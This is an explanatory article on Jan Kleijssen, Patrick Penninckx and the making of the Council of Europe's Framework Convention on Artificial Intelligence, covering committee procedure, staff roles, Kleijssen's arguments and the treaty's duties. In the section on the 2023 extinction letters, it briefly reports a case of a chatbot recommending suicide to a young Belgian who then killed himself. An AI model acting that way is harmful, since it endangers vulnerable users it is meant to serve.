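# Jan Kleijssen, Patrick Penninckx and the Council of Europe's AI treaty

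## The officials and their posts

Jan Kleijssen and Patrick Penninckx are former senior officials of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union, which has its own law on AI. Both men worked on the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding treaty on AI. The convention is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the member states' governments adopted it on 17 May 2024.

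Kleijssen, who is Dutch, was the director whose staff served the committee that first studied the idea of a treaty. Penninckx, who is Belgian, headed the department under him that dealt with AI. Both also argued for the treaty in public, but neither had a vote on it. A Council of Europe treaty is an agreement between states, and a staff member's influence on its text depends on how the permanent staff and the governments' delegates divide the work. Outsiders easily miss that division, partly because the staff do much of the visible work.

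### How the Council of Europe makes a treaty

The Council of Europe's decision-making body is its Committee of Ministers, which consists of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies. A treaty begins when the ministers set up a committee of state representatives and give it a written mandate with tasks and deadlines. The representatives negotiate a text and the ministers adopt it. Before the ministers adopted the AI treaty, the Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from the national parliaments, reviewed the negotiated draft and published an opinion.

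Adopting a treaty settles its wording but does not bind any state. A state signs to show that it intends to join, and takes on the obligations only when it ratifies, usually with its parliament's approval. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) on an April 2026 committee meeting, the European Union ratified the Framework Convention on 15 May 2026, two years after its adoption. At the meeting, the Council's director general for human rights urged everyone present to work towards ratification so that the treaty could enter into force.

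Three committees have carried out the AI work in turn. In an overview of its AI activities, the Council of Europe dates the start to 2019, when it gave the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) two years to examine whether a binding treaty was feasible. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), began work in 2022 and drafted and negotiated the treaty. All 46 member states took part in the negotiation, along with the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and six other non-member states. Another 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry also took part.

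The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) has been responsible for the work since 1 January 2026. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), CDNET is custodian of the treaty until it enters into force and its parties set up their own conference. The change from "ad hoc" to "steering" is also a change in the type of committee. Earlier rules (Council of Europe, 2011) limited ad hoc committees to a focused task and gave steering committees a planning role as well.

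### What the staff may do and what only states decide

Each committee has a secretariat drawn from the Council's permanent international staff. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), which the ministers' deputies adopted on 12 May 2021, governs the committees. CAHAI was by then more than halfway through its mandate and had started under the older rules of 2011. The Council's *Elections of the Bureau of the CDDG for 2022-2023* (2021), a notice to a different committee, includes an extract from the resolution. Every committee elects a chair and a vice-chair, and the chair conducts the proceedings and sums up the conclusions.

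CDNET's terms of reference give each member state one vote, however many people it sends. The Parliamentary Assembly, the European Court of Human Rights, the European Union and the civil society observers may attend but not vote, and the staff are not members of CDNET.

The draft report on CDNET's first meeting shows how the secretariat and the delegates divided the daily work. The meeting took place after both men had left, but under the same resolution that governed the CAI. Much of it concerned HUDERIA, the Council's non-binding method for assessing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For two planned parts of HUDERIA, one on responsibilities in AI projects and the other on public procurement, the delegates worked from discussion papers written by the secretariat. For a third part, they commented on a full draft, set 29 May as the deadline for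 written comments, and instructed the secretariat to revise the draft. The secretariat also briefed the delegates on the committee's mandate and rules of procedure.

The secretariat could organise the discussion of other items at the same meeting, but only the delegates could decide them. The delegates elected the chair, and it was up to them whether CDNET would deal only with AI or with other technologies too. They also decided which organisations to admit as observers. The committee dropped one application after the applicant stopped answering letters and the secretariat had tried several times to reach it. Türkiye objected to another applicant, the International Network Against Cyber Hate. The committee closed that matter on 16 April, reopened it the next day on a motion from the Netherlands, failed to agree on whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers, and put off the decision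 until June.

The job also includes hiring outside experts. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute and Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, appear as "consultants to the secretariat" in the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023) for the CAI's third meeting, on 11–13 January 2023. Leslie was still advising on drafts in April 2026. Legal advice comes from lawyers inside the secretariat and from a separate directorate for public international law, whose director also attended the January meeting.

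In *Justice and beyond*, a Justice Trends interview evidently from 2021, Kleijssen said that his directorate provided CAHAI's secretariat and that he was therefore responsible for the committee's "organisation and management". He did not claim to decide the outcome. The decision to open formal negotiations lay with the Committee of Ministers, and he hoped it would take that decision before the end of the year.

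The secretariat still has considerable influence because it runs the process. CDNET's mandate provides for two full meetings a year, each lasting three days. Most delegates have other duties in a ministry at home, while the secretariat works on the subject all year, so its papers tend to determine which options the delegates discuss and in what words. The delegates can strike out any line, and the staff do not always draft alone. In April 2026, the committee told the chair and the secretariat to prepare one of the HUDERIA texts together.

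### The chairs and the chain of posts

The chairs came from national delegations, and none of them worked for Kleijssen or Penninckx. Gregor Strojin of Slovenia chaired CAHAI, and Thomas Schneider of Switzerland chaired the CAI while it negotiated the treaty. The January 2023 list shows both in their countries' delegations, Strojin as a senior adviser at Slovenia's Supreme Court and Schneider as an ambassador and vice-director of the Swiss communications office. Mario Hernández Ramos, a professor of constitutional law in Madrid, was then one of Spain's delegates. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2025) for the CAI's November 2025 meeting shows him as its chair, and in April 2026 CDNET elected him its first chair, with Schneider as vice-chair. The chair sums up what a meeting has agreed, and so has a say over the text that no member of staff has.

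The staff posts have four levels: the director general, who heads the Directorate General of Human Rights and Rule of Law; a director; a head of department; and the head of a small unit, who is also the committee's secretary. Kleijssen was a director and Penninckx a head of department, so there was one layer of management between Penninckx and the committee's papers, and two between Kleijssen and the papers. Two participant lists and two Council of Europe staff charts, *Directorate General Human Rights and Rule of Law (DGI)* (2024) and *Directorate General Human Rights and Rule of Law (DGI)* (2025), show who held each post and when.

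| Post | January 2023 | September 2024 | February 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director general | not on the list | Gianluca Esposito | Gianluca Esposito | Gianluca Esposito |
| Director | Jan Kleijssen | Hanne Juncher | Hanne Juncher | Hanne Juncher |
| Head of department | Patrick Penninckx | Patrick Penninckx | Matthias Kloth | Matthias Kloth |
| Head of unit, committee secretary | Kristian Bartholin | Kristian Bartholin | Albina Ovcearenco | Albina Ovcearenco |

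Bartholin and his team were the staff closest to the treaty's wording. Bartholin, a Danish lawyer, became secretary of the CAI in 2022. He had spent eight years as co-secretary of the Council's counter-terrorism committee, according to the OECD biography *Kristian Bartholin*, and had earlier worked for Danish ministries and, on secondment, for the European Commission. In January 2023 his team consisted of co-secretary Louise Riondel, administrator Vadim Pak, an assistant and a trainee. By February 2025 Bartholin had moved to the data protection unit, and Ovcearenco, who had run it, had taken over Bartholin's former unit.

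The Council of Europe's list for the April 2026 meeting names Pak as senior legal adviser in a unit that had grown to nine people. He is the only one of the five from January 2023 still in it. Pak is therefore a better first contact than either of the two senior men for anyone seeking one staff member who saw both the negotiation and its aftermath from inside the secretariat.

### Jan Kleijssen

Kleijssen joined the Council in 1983 as a lawyer with the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints before they reached the Strasbourg court. Four years later he moved to the staff of the Parliamentary Assembly, where he was secretary to its Political Affairs Committee through the 1990s, when much of central and eastern Europe joined the Council. He then ran the Secretary General's private office until 2004. He returned to the Assembly, then moved to the human rights directorate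 general in 2006 as director of standard-setting, preparing treaties and recommendations. In 2011 he became director for Information Society and Action against Crime, the post he held when the AI work began.

Kleijssen had a staff of about 200 and duties that ranged from data protection and cybercrime to terrorism, prisons and money laundering, according to a speaker biography for a Swiss security conference (Swiss Cyber Storm, *Jan Kleijssen*, 2025). Asked in a 2021 Justice Trends interview which subjects were the most pressing, he talked about the pandemic, counterfeit medicines, corruption and terrorism. He discussed AI only when the interviewer raised it. Justice Trends is written mainly for people who run prisons and courts, which may have influenced his answer, but a director with that many subjects cannot have spent most of his week on one committee. He did have long experience of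 how the institution works, and access to the people at the top of it.

Kleijssen left his post as director in February 2023, according to the Swiss biography. Some accounts say he retired in 2022, but the Council of Europe still listed him as director for the CAI meeting of 11–13 January 2023. He was therefore in office for all of CAHAI's work and the CAI's first three meetings, but left about fifteen months before the ministers adopted the treaty.

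After leaving the Council of Europe, Kleijssen became an independent consultant and joined the advisory board of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI and had observer status in the treaty talks. In November 2025 and April 2026 he attended meetings for ALLAI, without a vote, of the kind his staff had once organised. The participant lists for both meetings call him a "former human rights director" of the Council, which is imprecise. His directorate was part of the directorate general for human rights, but he worked on digital policy and crime.

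### Patrick Penninckx

Penninckx came to the Council from the youth wing of the Catholic labour movement, where he had been European secretary general of the International Young Christian Workers. The Council of Europe's *Curriculum Vitae* of August 2020 lists his posts since then. He spent his first eleven years at the Council, from 1989, in youth education and training. He then held posts in political affairs and human resources, with a year between them as full-time chair of the staff committee. From 2005 he was a special adviser to the Secretary General. From 2009 he ran the Pompidou Group, the Council's body for cooperation on drugs policy, and advised on the Council's internal reform. In 2014 he took over the Information Society Department.

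His degree was in social and political sciences, with a major in public administration, and most of his posts before 2014 involved managing people and programmes rather than treaty law. The department covered freedom of expression, internet governance, cybercrime, data protection and AI, and he was also responsible for the Council's partnerships with companies.

The date of Penninckx's departure is less certain than Kleijssen's. The staff chart of 1 September 2024 lists him as head of the department, by then called Digital Development and Governance. The chart of 1 February 2025 lists Kloth as head, and the department now also covers sport. In June 2025 an interviewer remarked that Penninckx had been Secretary General of the European Seniors' Union, an older people's organisation close to the centre-right European People's Party, for "nearly a year". Penninckx replied that he had taken on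 the unpaid role after retiring from the Council. Taken literally, the European Seniors' Union's *Interview with Patrick Penninckx* (2025) would put his retirement in the summer of 2024, slightly before the September chart. Perhaps the chart was out of date, or the two roles overlapped. The interview also mentions a 35-year career at the Council, which, counted from 1989, would end in 2024.

Penninckx, unlike Kleijssen, stayed for the whole negotiation of the treaty, which the ministers adopted in May 2024. A difference of a few months in his dates therefore makes little difference to his part in it.

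## Jan Kleijssen and the launch of the treaty project

Kleijssen made his main contribution before drafting of the treaty began. Between 2018 and 2021, the Council of Europe went from having no plan for an AI treaty to listing what one might contain. Throughout those years, he said openly what he thought the outcome should be.

### From a reform plan to a treaty committee

In 2018, after the foreign ministers met in Elsinore, Denmark, the Secretary General asked Kleijssen to lead the work on proposals for the Council's future. According to a profile of him on Leiden University's website, in effect his own CV, these proposals served as a basis for decisions the ministers took in Helsinki in May 2019. The profile does not mention AI among the proposals. But in *How to regulate the development of artificial intelligence?*, an undated piece from about 2019, Kleijssen wrote that, as part of the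 Elsinore reform, the Secretary General would ask the Committee of Ministers to treat AI regulation as one of the major challenges of the years to 2028.

Kleijssen spoke at a separate event in Helsinki, the conference "Governing the Game Changer" of 26–27 February 2019. His speech is included in *Jan Kleijssen Director*, the Council of Europe's list of his speeches and interviews. The conference website also carried interviews with him and Ambassador Corina Călugăru. The Parliamentary Assembly had already passed a recommendation on AI and human rights in April 2017, and on 13 February 2019 the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, had adopted a declaration on the power of algorithms to manipulate people.

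The mandate that the Committee of Ministers gave CAHAI in September 2019 left open whether there would be a treaty. On 20 February 2020, while CAHAI was still mapping the existing law, Kleijssen argued for one in a speech to a committee of the European Parliament. The text of the speech, in the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence in Criminal Law* (2020), ends with a personal appeal: "I call for a binding framework in the form of a Framework Convention". He wanted it open to states outside Europe. The governments later chose that form, but the Council had used framework conventions before, so the match proves little about his influence. The speech does show a director campaigning for a treaty while his staff were organising the committee that had to consider whether there should be one.

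CAHAI's members unanimously approved its feasibility study in December 2020. Kleijssen summarized the result in a speech to a European forum on internet governance, transcribed in EuroDIG's *Keynote 02 2022* (2022). He said that existing laws and ethics charters dealt with parts of the problem but did not ensure that AI, especially when used by governments, would respect human rights and the rule of law.

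During 2021 CAHAI worked out what a treaty could contain: people should know when they are dealing with a machine, a human should meaningfully oversee the system, and anyone harmed should have a remedy. Tech For Good's *Human Rights In The Age Of AI*, based on a 2022 interview with Kleijssen, adds that CAHAI proposed sorting AI systems into classes such as low, high and unacceptable risk. CAHAI also wanted the rules to apply to both public and private actors.

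The members agreed unanimously that something more was necessary, but were less united on making it binding. Kleijssen told the EuroDIG audience that an "overwhelming majority" of states and other participants had wanted a treaty, and that the alternative was a recommendation. Even in June 2022, two months after the CAI had started work, he said only that he hoped the result would be binding. He told Tech For Good that most member states had no settled position on AI and that their ministries disagreed. Justice ministries leaned towards common rules, while some economics ministries feared losing ground to the United States and China. Kleijssen's position probably counted most in these years, because a secretariat has more room to shape a discussion when delegates arrive without instructions.

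### "Pushed hard"

Four months after leaving the Council, Kleijssen (2023) said in a lecture at Leiden, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, that he had "pushed hard" for the Council to take up AI governance. ALLAI (2023) called him "the driving force behind the AI-treaty". Both descriptions come from interested parties, since Kleijssen was talking about his own career and ALLAI was announcing that he had joined its advisory board. ALLAI also had a stake in the project as an observer, and its president, Catelijne Muller, had written a report for CAHAI in 2020.

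Hans Franken, a former member of the Parliamentary Assembly, praised Kleijssen's drafting after the Leiden lecture, which bears Franken's name. But Franken was thanking a guest, and the two had worked together between 2010 and 2015, before the AI project. Kleijssen has been more modest elsewhere. Swiss Cyber Storm's *AI and Human Rights* (2025), the abstract of his talk at a security conference, contains nearly the same sentence as the lecture, except that in the abstract "the Council gradually began to address AI governance", with no mention of anyone pushing it to do so.

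The dates and texts of Kleijssen's speeches confirm that he argued for a treaty early and repeatedly. There is no public evidence that any government changed its position because of him, and the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) was making its own demands. PACE later recalled that it had already asked in 2020 for a binding instrument that would cover private companies as well as states.

A director can propose subjects for the Council to examine. In the 2022 interview, Kleijssen mentioned that he had just proposed that it look at the metaverse, the idea of shared virtual worlds. By April 2026, according to a Council of Europe participant list, an expert was working for the Council on a feasibility study of free expression in "immersive realities". Such a proposal can lead to this kind of study, though his may not have caused this one.

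### The case for binding law

Kleijssen started from the view that the world had plenty of principles for AI but no way to enforce them. In his Brussels speech he cited a count by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights of more than 260 non-binding texts since 2016. Such texts put no legal duty on governments and give citizens nothing to rely on in court. He told Tech For Good that he took inspiration from them, but that "we cannot go to court and invoke an ethical standard".

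Human rights law binds governments, and Kleijssen accepted that the European Convention on Human Rights already applies to decisions made by machines. In his Justice Trends interview he said it covers the concerns about AI only "in part". A court can rule on a violation after it has happened, but Kleijssen wanted rules for every stage from design to use, so that someone would have to test a system before it did any damage. States require judges to train for a long time before they may decide a case, and he argued that a state that hands some of those decisions to a machine should demand similar quality from the machine and the people who build it. He did not want the same rules for everything, because a music playlist has little effect on anyone's rights, unlike a court ruling or a decision on a job application.

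The main political objection was that regulation would hold back innovation. Kleijssen replied that common rules give companies a level playing field and make the public trust their products. His favourite example was the pharmaceutical industry, one of the world's most tightly regulated, which still produced a COVID-19 vaccine in record time. The example shows that strict rules and fast progress can coexist, but it is weaker as a guide to AI because governments also paid for much of the vaccine work, ordered doses in advance and sped up their own reviews.

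### Are the older treaties good precedents?

Kleijssen's answer to why a human rights organisation in Strasbourg should write the rules for AI was that it had done similar work before, on the data protection convention of 1981, the cybercrime convention of 2001 and the ban on human cloning. The first two have spread far beyond Europe. The cybercrime convention had 65 parties when he spoke to Justice Trends in 2021 and 84 after Kazakhstan joined in October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Calling for data protection and privacy experts*.

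But the cybercrime convention gives governments help they want from other countries in catching criminals and securing electronic evidence. An AI treaty mostly restricts what governments and companies may do, so there is less reason to expect a rush to join. The cybercrime convention is also no longer the only international treaty on cybercrime. Kleijssen's Swiss Cyber Storm abstract still describes it that way, although the United Nations General Assembly had adopted another in December 2024.

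The data protection convention is closer to the AI treaty, since it does restrain governments. Sweden, West Germany and France all had data protection laws in the 1970s, so the abstract's claim that "virtually no country" had such legislation when the Council wrote the convention is too strong. The drafters could learn from those laws, whereas CAHAI had no comparable body of national AI law to draw on.

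Cloning is the weakest of the three. In his early piece, Kleijssen presented the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine, which opened for signature in 1997, as a quick response to the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1996. But the Committee of Ministers had adopted the convention's text in November 1996, three months before scientists announced Dolly's birth. The quick response was a separate 1998 protocol that banned human cloning. A ban on one well-defined act is also much easier to agree on than rules for a technology with thousands of uses.

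The best reply to these objections is that a framework convention can state general duties and leave each country to decide how to meet them, as the data protection convention did. That makes the precedents more relevant, but it also means the treaty requires less of those countries.

### Amazon and the Dutch benefits scandal

Kleijssen usually argued from examples, and he was not always careful with them. He told Justice Trends that just before the pandemic Amazon had announced it would stop using AI in recruitment. Amazon had no women in senior positions, he said, so the algorithm had concluded that women were unfit for such posts and excluded every female candidate.

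The original Reuters report, from October 2018, is less dramatic. Amazon's engineers had trained an experimental tool on ten years of applications, most of them from men. The tool learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Reuters described this problem in software and other technical jobs, and the tool lowered scores without excluding all women. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Reuters's sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. The case still supports his general point that a system trained on biased data will reproduce the bias.

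His main example was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which did far more harm. The Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded their benefits back. Tech For Good quotes him on a single mother with an income of €1,000 a month who had to repay €100,000 within six months. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

His figures changed as he retold the story. He spoke of more than 20,000 families and more than 1,000 children taken into care in the 2022 interview, 26,000 families and 1,600 children in the EuroDIG speech, and up to 35,000 people and some 3,000 children in the Leiden lecture. Later counts may explain part of the rise. The official counts of children include every removal from an affected family, whatever the reason.

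He told the EuroDIG audience that many things had gone wrong, but that the affair "originated in the use of artificial intelligence". A risk model did play a part. It selected applications for officials to check, and it treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. But officials also investigated whole groups of parents, such as all the clients of one childminding agency, and they did not need the model to do that.

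The ruinous sums came from the law and the way officials and judges applied it. A parent who had made a small mistake, or had not paid a minor part of the childcare costs, could lose the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld this practice until October 2019, reading the law as leaving no room for a proportionate decision. This was a more basic error than trusting the computer, which Kleijssen said the judges had done.

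The Dutch parliament asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body of constitutional lawyers, to examine the case. In its opinion of October 2021, the Commission found serious and systemic failings involving the legislature, the administration and the courts. According to Kleijssen's lecture, it also observed that algorithms had made discriminatory practices systematic.

Nobody can say what percentage of the harm came from the model and what percentage from the repayment rule, because a family had to be selected first and then subjected to the rule. On its own, the model could only lead to an inspection. If the model had been perfectly fair and the rule had stayed the same, the state would still have ruined people over small errors, though not the same people.

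The Netherlands was already bound by the European Convention on Human Rights and EU data protection law, which also weakens his claim to Tech For Good that Dutch citizens had "nothing to rely on" because ethical standards were not binding. The country failed to apply these rules in time. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but only years after the damage. A treaty that requires testing and human oversight before a system goes into use could still have helped.

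### His forecasts

Kleijssen was a better judge of timetables. In the 2021 Justice Trends interview, he hoped a treaty would be "on the table" within two and a half years, or around the end of 2023. A year later, he told the EuroDIG audience that the CAI had to produce its text by November 2023. He called that very fast and said United Nations treaties can take ten years or more.

The Secretary General announced the finished text on 15 March 2024, as Agence Europe reported. That was four months after the CAI's deadline and less than three months after the date Kleijssen had hoped for in 2021, which was close for a negotiation with dozens of governments. The ministers adopted the treaty in May, and it opened for signature on 5 September 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI*.

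To show how fast the Council could work, Kleijssen said that it had negotiated a protocol on foreign terrorist fighters in seven weeks after the attacks on Charlie Hebdo and the Bataclan. He was wrong about the Bataclan, which was attacked in November 2015, after the protocol had opened for signature that October.

### The partnership with technology companies

Kleijssen often mentioned that companies sat at the table with the governments. They joined through a partnership scheme that the Council of Europe set up on his initiative, according to his profile at Leiden University. The member states had backed the idea in March 2016 by adopting an internet strategy that called for dialogue and cooperation with internet companies, according to the Council's background note on the scheme.

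On 8 November 2017 the Secretary General, Thorbjørn Jagland, exchanged letters with eight companies and six industry associations. The Council of Europe (2017) named Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft among the companies. Two more partners joined in 2018 and nine in 2020, bringing the total to 25, according to a later Council of Europe leaflet. In his 2023 lecture, Kleijssen gave the total as 28.

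Digital Watch's *Council of Europe expands cooperation with internet companies* lists the benefits for partners: they can discuss internet policy alongside governments, better understand the Council's legal work, and gain more public trust. Kleijssen used the companies' presence as an argument, telling the EuroDIG audience that the industry participants were "very much in favor" of good regulation. But companies that choose to join such a scheme are not a fair sample of the industry, and a firm can favour regulation in general while working to weaken a particular rule.

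The internet companies later stopped sending people to the AI committee (CAI), perhaps because they had lost interest. At its November 2025 meeting, the only participant whom the Council of Europe listed under "partner internet companies" came from the IEEE, an association of engineers. Some firms now work with the Council on narrower projects. Google, for example, has an agreement with it on teaching young people about online safety and AI.

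### The 2023 warnings about extinction

By the time of the Leiden lecture in June 2023, the public debate had moved from biased algorithms to the risk that AI could end humanity. Kleijssen asked whether his listeners should lose sleep over the open letters warning of catastrophe, and answered "no. At least not yet."

He called the letters "disingenuous" and was convinced that they were meant to feed the hype around the leading companies' products. He argued that a six-month pause would be hard to verify and would probably strengthen the market leaders against smaller competitors. In his view, the companies "behind the open letters" should deal with the risks that already existed. Besides the Dutch scandal, he mentioned vaccine disinformation, a young Belgian who had killed himself after a chatbot recommended suicide, the energy that training consumes, and autonomous weapons. He also noted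 that the letters put AI on the same level as pandemics and nuclear war but left out climate change.

Kleijssen was conflating two texts. The first was a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not.

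The second, from May 2023, was a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not call for a pause. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but Musk did not. Some researchers, including Bengio and Russell, signed both.

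Much of his criticism no longer applies once the pause letter and the May statement are considered separately. Altman and the other heads of leading laboratories had not asked for a pause. The pause would have applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would have stopped the leaders first and let smaller firms catch up. His suspicion is more plausible when applied to individuals. Musk was setting up his own AI company in the same month that he signed the pause letter, and the executives who signed the May statement kept building the systems they warned about. It is harder to see what Bengio stood to gain.

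The signatories also answered the complaint about present harms. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote when the May statement came out that bias, disinformation and cyberattacks were urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once. The pause letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs, and it called for regulators and audits. Kleijssen could have cited much of this as support. He did note, with some satisfaction, that Altman had mentioned the need for an international treaty and that European policymakers had begun work on one years earlier.

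One of his own warnings in the lecture was that by 2026 developers would have run out of fresh data made by humans and would have to train their models on the output of other models. He expected errors to grow as a result, but the models have kept improving.

### Back at the table for ALLAI

Kleijssen told the Leiden audience that he and Muller were representing ALLAI in the negotiations, but that he could not share details of the draft because the talks were held behind closed doors. He said he wanted the safeguards to cover all uses of AI, including private ones. As an observer, he could now press for particular content.

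He has continued this work since the treaty was adopted. In a 2025 talk for Swiss Cyber Storm, he presented the Council as a body that sets binding standards for the world, even if the EU and others sometimes overshadow it. That November he went to the CAI's last meeting, which Muller joined online. The Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025) reports that the committee adopted material there for HUDERIA, its risk assessment method. He was the only ALLAI representative listed for CDNET's first meeting in April 2026.

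## Patrick Penninckx and the drafting of the treaty

Penninckx headed the department responsible for AI throughout the negotiation and addressed the committee several times. However, the committee's papers attribute the first draft to the chair and the secretariat, and do not link him to any particular provision. His public role was mostly to explain the treaty.

### Who wrote the Zero Draft

At its first meeting, in Rome in April 2022, the CAI discussed an outline by the secretariat and unanimously recommended a binding treaty. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) records that the committee then told its chair, Thomas Schneider, to prepare a draft before the next meeting. The foreign ministers welcomed the recommendation in Turin on 20 May, according to a Council of Europe brochure.

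The result was the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022), dated 30 June and labelled "Proposal by the Chair". Schneider and the secretariat presented it together in September, and delegates thanked both for preparing it, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023). A notice on the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) states that the chair prepared it "with the support of the Secretariat".

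Schneider had less than three months to produce fifteen pages of legal text while also holding a senior job in the Swiss government, so Kristian Bartholin's team in the secretariat probably wrote much of it. Most of the ideas came from the list of possible elements that CAHAI had finished in 2021.

### Three readings

Many delegations could not yet negotiate when they first discussed the draft in September 2022. The EU had not agreed its negotiating mandate, so its 27 member states, more than half of the Council of Europe's members, could ask questions but not take official positions. Some non-European delegations wanted to settle the general direction before discussing details. Others asked for caution about binding duties, or for a treaty mainly about public authorities.

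The committee set up a Drafting Group of potential parties to the treaty, which excluded the civil society observers. In January 2023 it accepted the revised Zero Draft as the basis for its work. The group started with the final clauses, on matters such as signature and entry into force, and took up the first of the main chapters in April. The full committee commented on a chapter, the group redrafted it, and the secretariat circulated the new version with explanatory remarks.

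By April the delegates doubted they could finish by September 2023, their deadline at the time. In June they asked Schneider, with the secretariat's help, to prepare a consolidated draft by the end of the month, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) for that meeting. The draft the Council of Europe published in July is the best public evidence of what the staff contributed. An asterisk marks each provision that Schneider had drafted with the secretariat's help and the committee had not yet discussed. In October the committee again asked Schneider and the secretariat for proposals, this time based on the delegates' comments.

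In December the secretariat told the delegates that the next draft should come from the committee, "not the Chair and Secretariat", according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) for that meeting. The delegates finished the second reading, and the secretariat wrote up what they had negotiated. The third reading began in January 2024. On 14 March the committee approved the treaty, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2024), and left a few paragraphs of its explanatory report for delegates to settle in writing. The Parliamentary Assembly gave its opinion in April, and the ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May.

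### Penninckx at the meetings

Penninckx spoke at three meetings in a row in 2023. In February, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023), he told the delegates that they had a "window of opportunity" because the Council's heads of state and government were to meet in Reykjavik in May. He repeated the point when he closed the April meeting and added that the public was now debating the use of AI. In June he was one of the opening speakers.

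Penninckx had predicted that AI would matter at the Reykjavik summit, and the leaders there committed to finishing the treaty "as a priority", but there is no public evidence that he influenced the wording. From October, Kleijssen's successor, Hanne Juncher, spoke for the directorate, so Penninckx may only have been standing in for a director.

In January and March 2024, the Council of Europe still listed Penninckx separately from Bartholin's team, the CAI's secretariat. He may have commented on drafts internally, but no such comments are public.

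The committee was more specific about Kleijssen. At his last meeting as director, in January 2023, it thanked him for "his key role in the Organisation taking up this important work", according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023). This tribute came from the states' own committee and supports Kleijssen's account of the launch, although people are generous at farewells. The committee's decisions up to March 2024 contain no similar tribute to Penninckx.

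### What the treaty requires

The adopted treaty sets out seven principles for the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- reliability
- safe innovation

States must also provide remedies. When a system could significantly affect human rights, someone must document how it works and how people use it. The people affected should receive enough information to contest a decision and must be able to complain to an authority.

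States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each state needs at least one independent body to oversee compliance, and must report regularly to a conference of all the parties. States must also stop AI from undermining the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice, according to the Council's announcement, reproduced in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is an American research group that was an observer in the talks.

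Several of these duties are weaker than those in the first draft:

| Subject | Zero Draft, June 2022 | Revised Zero Draft, January 2023 | Adopted treaty, May 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned uses | Bans some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring and public authorities' use of biometrics to infer emotions | Has no article on banned practices | Each state must consider whether to ban certain uses |
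| Decisions affecting human rights | Right to human review | Right to human review | Effective safeguards, with no explicit right to human review |
| Dealing with a machine | Right to know, and where appropriate the option of a human | The same | States must "seek to ensure" that people know, as appropriate for the context |
| Method for assessing risk | States must follow a model in an appendix | Has no appendix | States choose their own method |

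The chair and secretariat left the list of bans out of their January revision, before the Drafting Group began its work. Delegates had asked about these "red lines" in September 2022. The chair and secretariat were probably responding to the states, but the change shows how much they could alter the text between meetings.

### How Penninckx presented the treaty

Penninckx's fullest public account of the treaty is in two sets of slides. He presented *Council of Europe AI policies* (Penninckx, 2023) in December, while the states were still negotiating. *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Penninckx, 2024) was for a workshop with technology companies in Strasbourg on 21 May, four days after the treaty's adoption.

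Penninckx's case for a global treaty was that companies needed the same rules "in like-minded countries not just in Europe but globally", and he wrote of a "window of opportunity" for setting standards with worldwide reach. Kleijssen had used the same phrase in September 2022, warning more bluntly that undemocratic states might otherwise set the world's standards. Penninckx's department had argued for globally usable rules in 2019, writing in the Council of Europe's comments on a United Nations report that "fragmentation of rules hinders effectiveness and progress". Some of his December slides also match the secretariat's 2022 description of the Zero Draft almost word for word. He was making the institution's standard case, and it is hard to find a personal view in it.

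The treaty is less open than he suggests in his slides. The Council's members, the EU and the 11 other states that took part in the negotiation may sign it. Any other country can join only once the treaty is in force, by invitation and with the consent of every party.

In May he added a slide on the EU's AI Act, which the EU's governments gave final approval the same day. He called the two texts complementary, which is a fair description. The AI Act is directly binding law on selling and using AI systems in the EU, while the treaty is an agreement between states and lets EU members apply EU rules in their dealings with each other.

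When the EU ratified the treaty in 2026, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act. The Dutch government's Treaty Database includes the declaration in its record *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The treaty therefore probably adds few duties to those that companies in the EU already have.

Penninckx was less exact about who has to do what. He told the companies that the treaty obliged "relevant AI actors" to assess risks. The adopted text instead requires states to have suitable measures in place, and a company has to assess risks only if national law requires it. He also listed telling people that they are dealing with an AI system as a requirement, omitting the treaty's qualifier "seek to ensure".

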